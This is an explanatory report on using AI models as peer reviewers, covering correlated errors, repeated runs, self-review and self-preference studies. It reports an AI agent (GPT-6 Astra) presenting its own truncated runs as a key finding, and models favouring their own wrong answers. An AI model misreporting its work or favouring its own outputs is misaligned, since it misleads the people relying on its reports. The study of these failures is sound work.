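| φ | Both miss | At least one catches | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 84.0% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 23.2% | 76.8% | 42% |
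| 0.6 | 30.4% | 69.6% | 24% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% |

The second reviewer catches 60% of all errors in every row, so a benchmark that tests reviewers separately can't distinguish these cases. But an author needs the second reviewer only for the errors the first one missed, and with φ = 0.6 it catches just 24% of those.

A worse reviewer can therefore be a better second check. A reviewer that catches only 30% of errors, but misses them independently of the first, would raise the total to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72%. That is more than the 69.6% from a second 60% reviewer with φ = 0.6. (φ can also be negative, for instance if one reviewer concentrates on equations and the other on citations. Two 60% reviewers could then catch everything between them.)

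The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of a paper's correct equations, and the author looks only at objections that both raise. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, both will wrongly object to 1% of the correct equations. With φ = 0.6, the figure is 6.4%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence for an objection than it seems.

### Noise and bias in repeated runs

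The easiest way to get a second review is to run the same model again. The effect is simplest to explain for scores, which have three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise.

A model's score for a paper combines the paper's quality, meaning the score it deserves, with noise and bias. Noise changes at random from run to run. Bias, such as extra credit for polished prose, recurs whenever the same model reviews the same paper with the same prompt. Averaging *n* runs divides the variance of the noise by *n* but does not change the bias.

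In October 2026, a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang measured how much AI review scores vary across repeated runs. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the team collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs per paper under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores across all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Most of the variation was small, with scores staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model.

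Voss considers this a failure to meet the most basic requirement for a reviewer, but giving ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model with a 94.5% chance of giving a paper its usual score on any one run will do so ten times in a row only about 57% of the time (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). GPT-6 Sol's scores may therefore be quite steady between runs.

Steady scores can still be wrong. A model that gave every paper a 6 would pass the Auckland test perfectly, and some models come close to giving every paper the same score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models rate 24 submissions to ICLR 2027 on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of them a 2.

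*Style over Substance?* (2026) collected ten reviews per paper from each model, for ten papers. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaging ten runs would reduce these to about 0.16 and 0.39, a worthwhile gain for Gemini.

The bias can be much larger than that. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8 and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave 7.9. Running the GPT model a thousand times would still leave its average about 2.5 points above the human average, and including the other two models' scores in the average would widen the gap.

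Guo's comparison of two versions of Claude Opus found little noise but large bias. Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the main sample on the accept side (3 or 4), while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated 12% there. Rerunning each version moved just one paper across the accept threshold. An editor who reran either version would get consistent ratings, but the two versions' ratings can't both be right. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the figures were 92% and 12%, so the new prompt didn't reconcile them.

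Averaging repeated scores removes noise but doesn't improve the verdicts if bias is the main problem. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this by scoring 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. With a fixed cut-off of 6, agreement with the correct verdicts stayed between 0.046 and 0.052, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, however many of the five runs were averaged. There was plenty of noise to remove, since in a larger test GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the same papers correlated at only 0.36 between runs.

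### How many reviewers five runs are worth

A constant bias is fairly easy to correct by measuring it and subtracting it. The rest of a model's bias varies from paper to paper. For example, the model might mark down papers about limitations more than papers about methods. Repeating the review doesn't remove this kind of bias, because each run gives the same paper the same undeserved penalty or credit.

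Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors in two runs' scores, leaving out any constant bias. If bias accounts for 60% of the variance in those errors and noise for 40%, ρ is 0.6. The effective number of reviewers is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the number of independent reviewers, each as accurate as a single run, whose average would be as accurate as the average of the *n* runs. For five runs with ρ = 0.6, it is

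5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5.

Ten runs of one model count as about 1.6 reviewers, and no number of runs can count as more than 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. This is the same design-effect correction that reduced 200 cells from four mice to about eight independent ones. It applies here because reviews by one model are correlated, as cells from one mouse are.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because measuring ρ requires knowing what score each paper deserves. The correlation between scores is not a substitute for ρ. Guo found correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 between the paper rankings from two runs of the same Opus version, but some of that agreement may come from both runs recognising which papers are better.

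Human reviewers disagree far more. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. A single human rating is therefore a poor guide, but independent mistakes partly cancel out when a conference averages several ratings. Models' mistakes cancel out less, even when the models come from different families. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

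### Two different lists from the same model

Two reviews by one model often raise different points, so they can look like the work of two independent reviewers. Suppose a paper contains 20 errors and the model can recognise 10 of them. Each review has a 60% chance of mentioning each of those 10, so it reports 6 errors on average. Two reviews will have an average of 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6 errors in common and will report 10 × (1 − 0.4²) = 8.4 between them. More than half of the errors they report will therefore be mentioned in only one review.

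An author could reasonably find the second review useful, but later reviews would add less. Five reviews would find 9.9 of the 20 errors on average, and fifty would find 10. Five independent reviewers with the same 30% detection rate would find 20 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 16.6.

In practice, repeated reviews are also far from independent. Sakana AI's reviewer caught 28.3% of planted contradictions in a single review and 41.0% in four, but four reviews with independent misses would have caught about 74% (1 − 0.717⁴). The reviews in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment also varied a great deal, but the variation did not help the systems catch the planted faults.

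### Song's four kinds of independence

Anyone who wants a second review to miss different errors has to change something that causes the misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four kinds of independence between a model that writes a text and a model that reviews it:

- Context: the reviewer does not see the conversation in which the first model wrote the text.
- Time: the reviewer works in a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds of review.
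- Structure: the reviewer does not work under the writer in a hierarchy, which might lead it to defer to the writer's conclusions.
- Model: the reviewer is a different model, usually from a different developer.

Song also considers withholding the original request, so that the reviewer has to judge the text on its merits instead of checking it against the instructions. The same distinctions apply to two reviews of a human-written paper, with the first reviewer in the writer's role.

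Context, time and structure all affect whether one reviewer can influence another. A reviewer that can read an earlier verdict may repeat it, including its mistakes. When the eight models in Mueller's study read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together without agreeing more with human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Keeping reviewers from seeing one another's reviews prevents this influence.

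But a model in a new conversation has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) as in the old one, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge. If it has never learned why a field uses six animals per group, it will raise the same mistaken objection in both conversations. In Song's own experiment, changing the context made no clear difference to which errors a model found.

Only switching models changes the training behind the second check, and even that may not change it much. Song notes that a different model may still share training data with the first or make correlated errors. Developers probably train on many of the same papers and textbooks, and Garg (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies.

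Changing the prompt, which is not one of Song's four kinds, can matter more than starting a new conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reported far more mathematical errors when told to examine the mathematics, so a second review with that prompt would catch many that an ordinary report had missed. However, a prompt can help only with errors the model can recognise.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they receive the same incomplete material. If a conversion program drops a minus sign from an equation, two unrelated models will both read the wrong equation. If neither receives the code, neither can find a bug in it. Song's four kinds of independence don't cover this, since two reviewers could have all four and still work from the same damaged file.

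### Comparing overlap with chance

Researchers can measure φ by giving two reviewers papers with planted errors and recording which errors each one catches. Their agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they tend to miss the same errors, because two good reviewers will often agree because both are right. If each catches 90% of the errors and their misses are independent, both will catch an error 81% of the time and both will miss it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of the errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% will agree on only 52%, although φ is zero for both pairs.

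The number of errors two reviewers both catch is meaningful only when compared with the number expected by chance from their separate detection rates. In Song's experiment, for example, two reviewers caught 56 and 64 of 150 planted errors. Both caught 35 of the same errors, compared with about 24 expected by chance (56 × 64 / 150), so the correlation between their detections (φ) was about 0.31.

A small overlap can mislead in the same way, by making two reviews look more independent than they are. In the example with 20 errors, both reviews find 3.6 of the 8.4 errors that at least one of them finds, an overlap of 43%. Two independent reviewers with the same detection rate would have an overlap of only 18%.

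Even an overlap well above chance doesn't prove that shared training is responsible, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. A wrong setting deep in the methods section, for example, is harder to spot than a percentage above 100. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared many models on the same 27,842 test items. The models' median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for item difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018, so hard items could explain most of the tendency to fail together.

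Adjusting for difficulty in this way doesn't rule out shared blind spots, because the adjustment estimates an item's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model has learned the same misconception, the items that depend on it will look hard, and the adjustment will remove the correlation that the misconception caused. Comparing the models with people who know the subject would help to show whether the items are hard or the models share a misconception.

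The reason a model missed an error affects what to try next. A model with different training may catch an error that the first model missed because of a misconception, but finding an error that is hard to see in the text may require the data or a calculation.

In an ordinary review, nobody has a list of the errors, so nobody can count the ones that both reviewers missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then make a second catch. If the catches are independent, they can estimate the total by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of marked fish in the second. For the two reviews of the paper with 20 errors, this method gives 6 × 6 / 3.6 = 10. That is the number of errors the model can recognise, and the estimate would still be 10 if the paper contained a hundred more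 that the model cannot recognise.

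## A model reviewing its own work

Errors that a model can't recognise are a bigger problem when the same model wrote the paper. A model that can recognise an error, such as percentages that add up to 115, will rarely make it, so the mistakes left in its text are more likely to be ones it can't recognise. It also makes slips, such as copying 4 minutes as 6, which a second reading can catch. The value of a self-review depends largely on what share of the remaining mistakes are slips.

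### Four kinds of self-review

Suppose a model analyses the 200 cells from four mice and writes the paper, treating the cells as independent. If the user asks for a check in the same conversation, the model's context still includes its earlier reasoning, perhaps including a sentence on why each cell counts as a separate observation. The model may well repeat that reasoning. The same context can also help, because it includes the original request, which makes a forgotten requirement easier to notice.

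In a fresh-session review, the model reviews its own paper in a new conversation that contains only the finished text. It no longer sees its earlier reasoning, but it still has any gap in knowledge that affected that reasoning. It also judges the methods section by the same standards it used to write it.

A user can also ask the model to look again after a first review. The model's input then includes its earlier verdict, along with anything it approved. The request implies that something is still wrong, so the model may produce more objections whether or not there are more errors.

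Finally, the reviewer can be part of an automated research system, in which language models choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper. The built-in reviewer may be the same model with different instructions, and its verdict determines what the system does next. It could have better material than any outside referee, since it can use the code and logs. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that such systems could use tools like their own reviewer for an internal audit.

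Access to the logs may not be enough, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer that received only the write-up might find nothing inconsistent in it. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra with the logs could find the truncated runs, but it would have to suspect the limit, which the first copy had failed to do.

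### Song's test of the four arrangements

Song compared versions of these arrangements on ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. In separate sessions, Claude planted five errors in each text: a factual error, a contradiction and three kinds of gap, such as a missing function. Song then ran ten review conditions three times each on all 30 texts, which together contained 150 planted errors, for a total of 900 sessions.

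A program matched each objection to the planted errors by location and keywords. The main score was F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of objections that match a planted error, with the detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The scores were low throughout, partly because objections to real but unplanted mistakes counted as false alarms. The table gives average percentages for seven of the ten conditions. In the other three, GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models also received the original request, and their F1 scores ranged from 24.0% to 32.3%.

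| Reviewer | What it had in view | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | The text and the conversation that produced it | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, second look | The same, plus its first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, as a sub-agent | The text and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, fresh session | The text | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
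| GPT-5.4 | The text | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The text | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The text | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |

F1 was 27.1% in the same conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26). The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the detection rate fell slightly. The fresh session removed both the original request and the old reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

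Song had earlier reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but that test used only the first of the three runs. Fresh sessions scored 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, so a lucky first run evidently made them look much more useful than they are. The new analysis also drops one of the same-conversation runs because 92% of its recorded objections appear word for word in the script that created the record files, so they may not be what the model wrote.

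The second look had the lowest F1, 21.7%, and was the only condition that differed significantly from the fresh session. Claude was told to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. This could lower the score without any loss of ability, because Claude may already have reported the easiest errors in the first review. But an author who asks for a second look wants Claude to find new errors, and it found few. In the first run, a same-conversation review and a second look together found 53 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two fresh-session reviews.

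The sub-agent condition is the closest to a built-in reviewer, because a main model hands the text to another instance of itself. Its F1 of 23.8% was lower than the fresh session's, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. In an earlier pilot by Song, a worker, a verifier and a director handled a task in turn. The verifier and director could read the earlier conclusions, and only confirmed them.

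However it is set up, a self-review is likely to be weakest at finding omissions. In fresh sessions, Claude found 48% of the factual errors and 37% of the contradictions, but only 13% to 19% of the omissions, depending on the kind.

### A second copy or a different model

Song also compared pairs of reviews. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while a review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points is significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

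However, GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, so the gain may have little to do with combining different models. In the 29 texts where no session had failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gain of 4.1 percentage points (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Using the better model twice would therefore account for roughly 10 of the 14 points. The rest may come from combining two different models, or from chance.

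There is some evidence that different models find different errors. On average, two fresh-session reviews by Claude shared 52% of their findings. The overlap between Claude's fresh-session and same-conversation reviews was 60%, so removing the old conversation didn't noticeably change what Claude found. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped less with those by GPT-5.4 (46%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (37%). However, overlap also falls when two reviewers find different numbers of errors, so the lower figures don't prove that the models miss different errors.

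The type of text also seems to matter. On code, Claude's fresh sessions had the highest F1 of any condition (40.7%). On tutorials, all six conditions with a different model had higher F1 scores (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). A research paper is more like a tutorial than a Python function, so the tutorial result would be more relevant to reviewing papers. But there were only ten tutorials, and Song did not test whether the difference is significant.

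A different model has its own gaps in knowledge, and some of them caused false alarms. A keyword search classed 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini models as claims that a feature or tool associated with Claude does not exist.

All of this comes from one author's work on software texts, and Claude's reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the raw output. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it could credit an objection that named the right line but was about something else. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the keywords were mostly Korean, so the program may have missed some correct objections. The figures for pairs also come from a favourable run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song repeated the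 comparison on a public dataset of model answers with known errors, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.2.

Claude planted these errors on purpose, and a model can deliberately plant only mistakes it knows are mistakes. The experiment therefore also provides little evidence about whether a model reviewing its own work would catch mistakes it made because it didn't know better.

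### Mistakes the models made themselves

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize their own mistakes. Six small models with downloadable weights answered questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh session, and judged whether the answer was correct.

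On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) was between 52% and 60% depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model that accepts nearly everything would also accept most of its own errors, so Jin and colleagues had six models each judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. The models made 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

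They then repeated the comparison with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the six models favoured their own answers in both halves, but more so when the answers were wrong. A model accepted its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers, and its own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong ones. The 7.1-point difference has a confidence interval of 2.2 to 12.0. It ranged from 26 points for Gemma 4 to −7 for Phi-4, and for three of the six models it could not be distinguished from zero.

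Even without a preference for its own work, a model that checks an answer by solving the problem again will tend to repeat its mistake and approve the answer. Jin and colleagues had models solve 1,503 questions again after answering them incorrectly, without showing them their earlier answers. The new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 1,138 cases (76%) and was correct in only 125 (8%). Hiding the author's identity or starting a fresh session does not prevent these repeated mistakes.

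Relevant new information did help. In a small test on 40 images, the models judged statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when they received the coordinate needed to judge the statement, and 44% when they received the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

Jin and colleagues also built a procedure that makes a model's second attempt more useful. If the second answer differs from the first, the model turns the disagreement into one narrow question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the result decides whether the first answer stands. The procedure lowered the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, but its balanced accuracy of 61.2% implies that it accepted only 62% of the right answers.

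These are small models on a hard task, with an average accuracy of about 41% before any checking, so the percentages don't carry over to leading models that review papers, but the explanation probably does. A model that missed the problem with treating cells as independent when it wrote the paper has no obvious reason to catch it when it reads the paper.

### When models compare their own work with other work

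If an automated research system's model favours its own output, the system could discard a person's analysis and keep a worse one of its own. For now, the person's analysis may well be better. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

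A model that prefers its own output to a person's may favor machine-written work in general rather than its own in particular. The medical study can distinguish these two biases because its models judged their own answers against those of other models.

Self-preference has been a concern since at least 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues found that language models recognise their own text and favour it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports that the preference was stronger where recognition was better. Guey and Bougault wanted to know whether a model also resists valid corrections to its own writing.

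One experiment used tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. The program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, and a different model judged the same edit in a new conversation. Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 percentage points (interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there is no sign that models were more likely to reject valid edits to their own drafts.

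Almost all of the authors' rejections also came with a specific objection. In 38 of 39 cases the model named a flaw in the edit, for instance that it added a required name but spoiled the rhyme scheme of a limerick. Only one came down to preferring the original. (Some of these objections may have been fair, since the program checked only the instructions.)

The comparison is imperfect because the outside models differed a lot in strictness. They rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while models judging edits to their own drafts rejected between 13.7% and 17.5%. More importantly, the models in this test only had to decide whether to accept a correction they were given, which is much easier than noticing an error.

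Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether the models that judged reviews in their benchmark favoured reviewers built on their own company's models. For each of eight reviewers built on a single company's models, they measured how often that company's judge credited the reviewer with a detection, then subtracted the average rate for the other two judges. Favouritism would make the difference positive. It averaged −1.4 points in astrophysics and −0.2 in machine learning, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals were −0.4 and 0.7.

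They also examined the cases in which one judge disagreed with the other two. The judge from the reviewer's own company was the dissenter in 25% of the astrophysics cases and 23% of the machine-learning ones, compared with the third expected if all the judges dissented equally often. A judge that favored its own company's reviewers would often have been the only one to credit them, and there is no such pattern in the data. The test can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of report.

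### Why an answer key matters

Self-preference was weak or absent in both that benchmark and the revision test. The judges in the benchmark had a list of the planted errors and only had to decide whether a review mentioned them, such as the wrong speedup, which left little room for taste or a shared misconception. The models in the revision test had no list, but they could compare each edit with the instructions they were given.

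The medical questions had reference answers too, but the models never saw them and couldn't work them out. A person grading the experiment always needs such answers, but they don't help a reviewer that can't use them and has only its own judgment to go on.

A model reviewing its own paper can check percentages by adding them up and quotations by opening the sources. It has no comparable way to check whether the experiment needed another control or whether the result is interesting. Self-review is therefore more trustworthy on claims that a calculation or lookup could settle than on the questions people usually want a referee to answer.

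Zubeldia and colleagues tested for favouritism only among the judges who had the key. The judges of objections to clean copies had no key and agreed with one another much less, so a similar test on them would be more informative about ordinary reviewing.

### What has changed since 2024

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that models could become less accurate when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues the same year attributed the failure to difficulty finding errors rather than fixing them. This fits the revision test, in which models accepted most of the valid corrections supplied by someone else.

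The problem has persisted since those early studies, whose models are long out of date. Jin and colleagues had their medical models answer, check and revise over five rounds, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the narrower checking procedure, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the better checks prevented the decline but barely improved on the initial answers.

Training can make a model better at checking itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. They then tested how well each version judged solutions written by another model.

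Training the smallest model to solve problems made it better at solving them but barely changed its accuracy at judging solutions, which went from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training it to judge instead raised that accuracy to 62.3%. The largest of the three models reached 68.8% at judging after training on solving, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached after training on judging. The models trained only to judge also learned to solve problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

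These gains depended on an answer key during training, though the finished model works without one. A program checked each solution against the correct answer, and the model received feedback on whether its judgment was right. Nobody has such a key for the soundness of research papers. Planted errors could substitute for one, but the small model that Tu and colleagues trained that way found almost none of the errors in another benchmark.

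### Revising a paper until its reviewer is satisfied

An automated research system can keep revising a draft to address its reviewer's objections until the reviewer approves. An author with a chatbot can do the same in an afternoon. This may well improve the paper, but the final approval is no longer evidence that the paper is sound.

Suppose again that a paper contains 20 errors, of which the reviewer can recognise 10. After enough rounds of revision, those 10 are gone and the reviewer has no objections left. A paper with 100 errors that the reviewer can't recognise would end up with the same clean report. Before the revisions, the number of objections was some indication of how carefully each paper had been written, but afterwards it is zero for both.

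Chance makes this worse. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of approval each time, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of ten runs approves it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

even if nobody changes a word. A system that stops at the first approval will therefore pass most such papers within ten rounds. Anyone who sees only the last review has no way to tell that nine others rejected the paper.

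Revisions can also remove an objection without fixing the problem that prompted it, as Li and colleagues found in their simulated conference. A fresh reviewer may not notice the remaining errors. In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment, the fresh reviewer scored papers with leftover errors as high as the corrected ones.

A reviewer's wrongful approval does further harm inside a loop, because nothing then prompts the system to change the work. In the five-round medical experiment, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, depending on the dataset, and 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

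When a paper has been revised to satisfy a reviewer, that reviewer's final approval is weak evidence of the paper's quality, like a model's score on its own training data. Using a new session of the same model for the final verdict doesn't solve this, since it has the same blind spots as the session that guided the revisions.

An author can still improve a draft by repeatedly revising it in response to a model's reviews. But an editor who receives the paper with a favourable AI review needs to know which model the author used and for how many rounds of revision, and should give a favourable review from that model little weight.

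## What other models, tools and people add

An outside check helps to the extent that it doesn't repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. A model from another company has different weights, but it has probably learned from many of the same papers. A program that recomputes a speedup shares only its input numbers with the reviewer. A specialist may know things about a field that nobody has written down, but may adopt the model's mistakes if they read its report first.

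### The same wrong answer from different models

Garg measured how often different models make the same mistake, using more than 350 models. The largest dataset had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

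Choosing models from different companies made little difference on Helm, where sharing a developer raised the agreement by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, Garg's regression predicts 60% agreement on wrong answers. For two that are each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74,

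or 74%. The models an editor would most want to combine therefore tend to share more of their mistakes.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers on a test are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the second model is right when the first is wrong, which is what an author wants to know. It is more relevant to false alarms, because if two models object to the same correct equation for the same bad reason, the author will probably take the second objection as confirmation.

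*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, the three models together are worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasters. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1. However, the human figure comes from earlier research, not from the same questions. A surprising event also makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which has no obvious equivalent in reviewing.

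### Why AI reviews of the same paper overlap

Kim and colleagues studied overlap in actual reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They paired each criticism with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper, which gave 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 counted a pair as similar if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set, and the researchers corrected the totals for its error rates. Between two AI reviewers, 21.0% of the pairs were similar, compared with 3.1% between two human reviewers. (A more detailed analysis in the same paper gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

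Part of this sevenfold gap comes from the length of the reviews. Two reviewers who made the same four points would match on 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two who made the same nine points would match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 points and the human ones 8.8, so their maximum overlap is about 24% and 11%, respectively, if each point matches at most one other. The AI reviewers reached almost nine-tenths of their maximum and the human reviewers a little over a quarter of theirs. By this rough measure, the AI reviewers repeated one another about three times as much as the human reviewers did.

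The rest of the overlap may come from the instructions rather than from shared blind spots. All three models received the same six criteria and a limit of five points, which may have led each to choose the most prominent problems. Journal editors, by contrast, often pick referees with different expertise so that they will notice different things. Giving each model a different part of the paper to examine might reduce the overlap considerably.

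One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human reviewers' points, and three together raised 46.3%. The second and third models therefore helped, but three independent reviewers, each raising 26.9%, would together have raised about 61% (1 − 0.731³). Some of the shortfall may come from points that are hard for all the models, such as those that depend on a field's unwritten customs.

The three models together commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0% of the points the human referees raised, but they made the same criticism far less often. An author who replaced three referees with three models would miss about half of what the referees said about those passages.

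### Different systems on the same planted errors

Planted errors allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can count the ones that both reviewers missed. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations (φ) of 0.2 to 0.54 between the detections of six reviewing systems on their astrophysics papers. For two of the systems, they combined the reviews by GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini and counted an error as found if any of the three caught it, so the results don't show how closely one of these models matches another.

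The correlation (φ) between two of the best systems, Skepthical and Claude Code with the 978-line prompt, was only 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on both citation errors and numerical errors. With φ = 0.04, the formula for two correlated reviewers implies that the two systems together would find about 98% of the numerical errors, compared with 80% and 91% separately, and about 60% of the citation errors, compared with 47% and 27%.

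Skepthical and Claude Code both use Claude Opus 4.7 and had the same operating instructions. Skepthical also uses models from OpenAI and Google, but the main difference is that it must run certain checks, while Claude Code chooses its own. Changing the procedure may therefore increase independence as much as changing the model. However, the estimates for individual error types are imprecise. With 45 errors of each type, the standard error of φ is about 0.15, so a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with the data.

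Litvak found a larger benefit from combining systems. The best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, caught only 57 by itself but added more to the best model's total than any other system.

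That still falls short of independence. If the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Yet all eleven missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system mentioned that it was missing.

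Someone also has to read the combined output. The eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and Litvak didn't check how many were correct. An author could keep only the comments that several systems made, but would then miss any error that only one system caught, and catching those errors is the main reason for using several systems.

A gain from combining models can come from adding a better reviewer rather than from differences between the models. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer could explain most of the gain from adding its review.

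### Checks that anyone can repeat

A tool can replace a model's opinion with a result that other people can reproduce. To show the planted error in the 200-fold speedup, a model can write a line of code that divides the two running times and prints 130. An author who doubts the objection can run the same line and get the same answer.

Computer algebra does this for equations. To test whether two expressions are equal, a program subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. Another program can check that units match. One of the planted errors adds a galaxy's mass to an equation whose other terms are pure numbers, and a unit checker would reject the sum without using any astronomy. The equivalent for citations is to retrieve the cited work and quote the passage that contradicts the claim.

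A model still decides what to check and translates the paper's words into code, and either step can go wrong. If it misreads which time belongs to which method, the program will compute the wrong ratio. But the mistake will be visible in the code, where an author can point it out.

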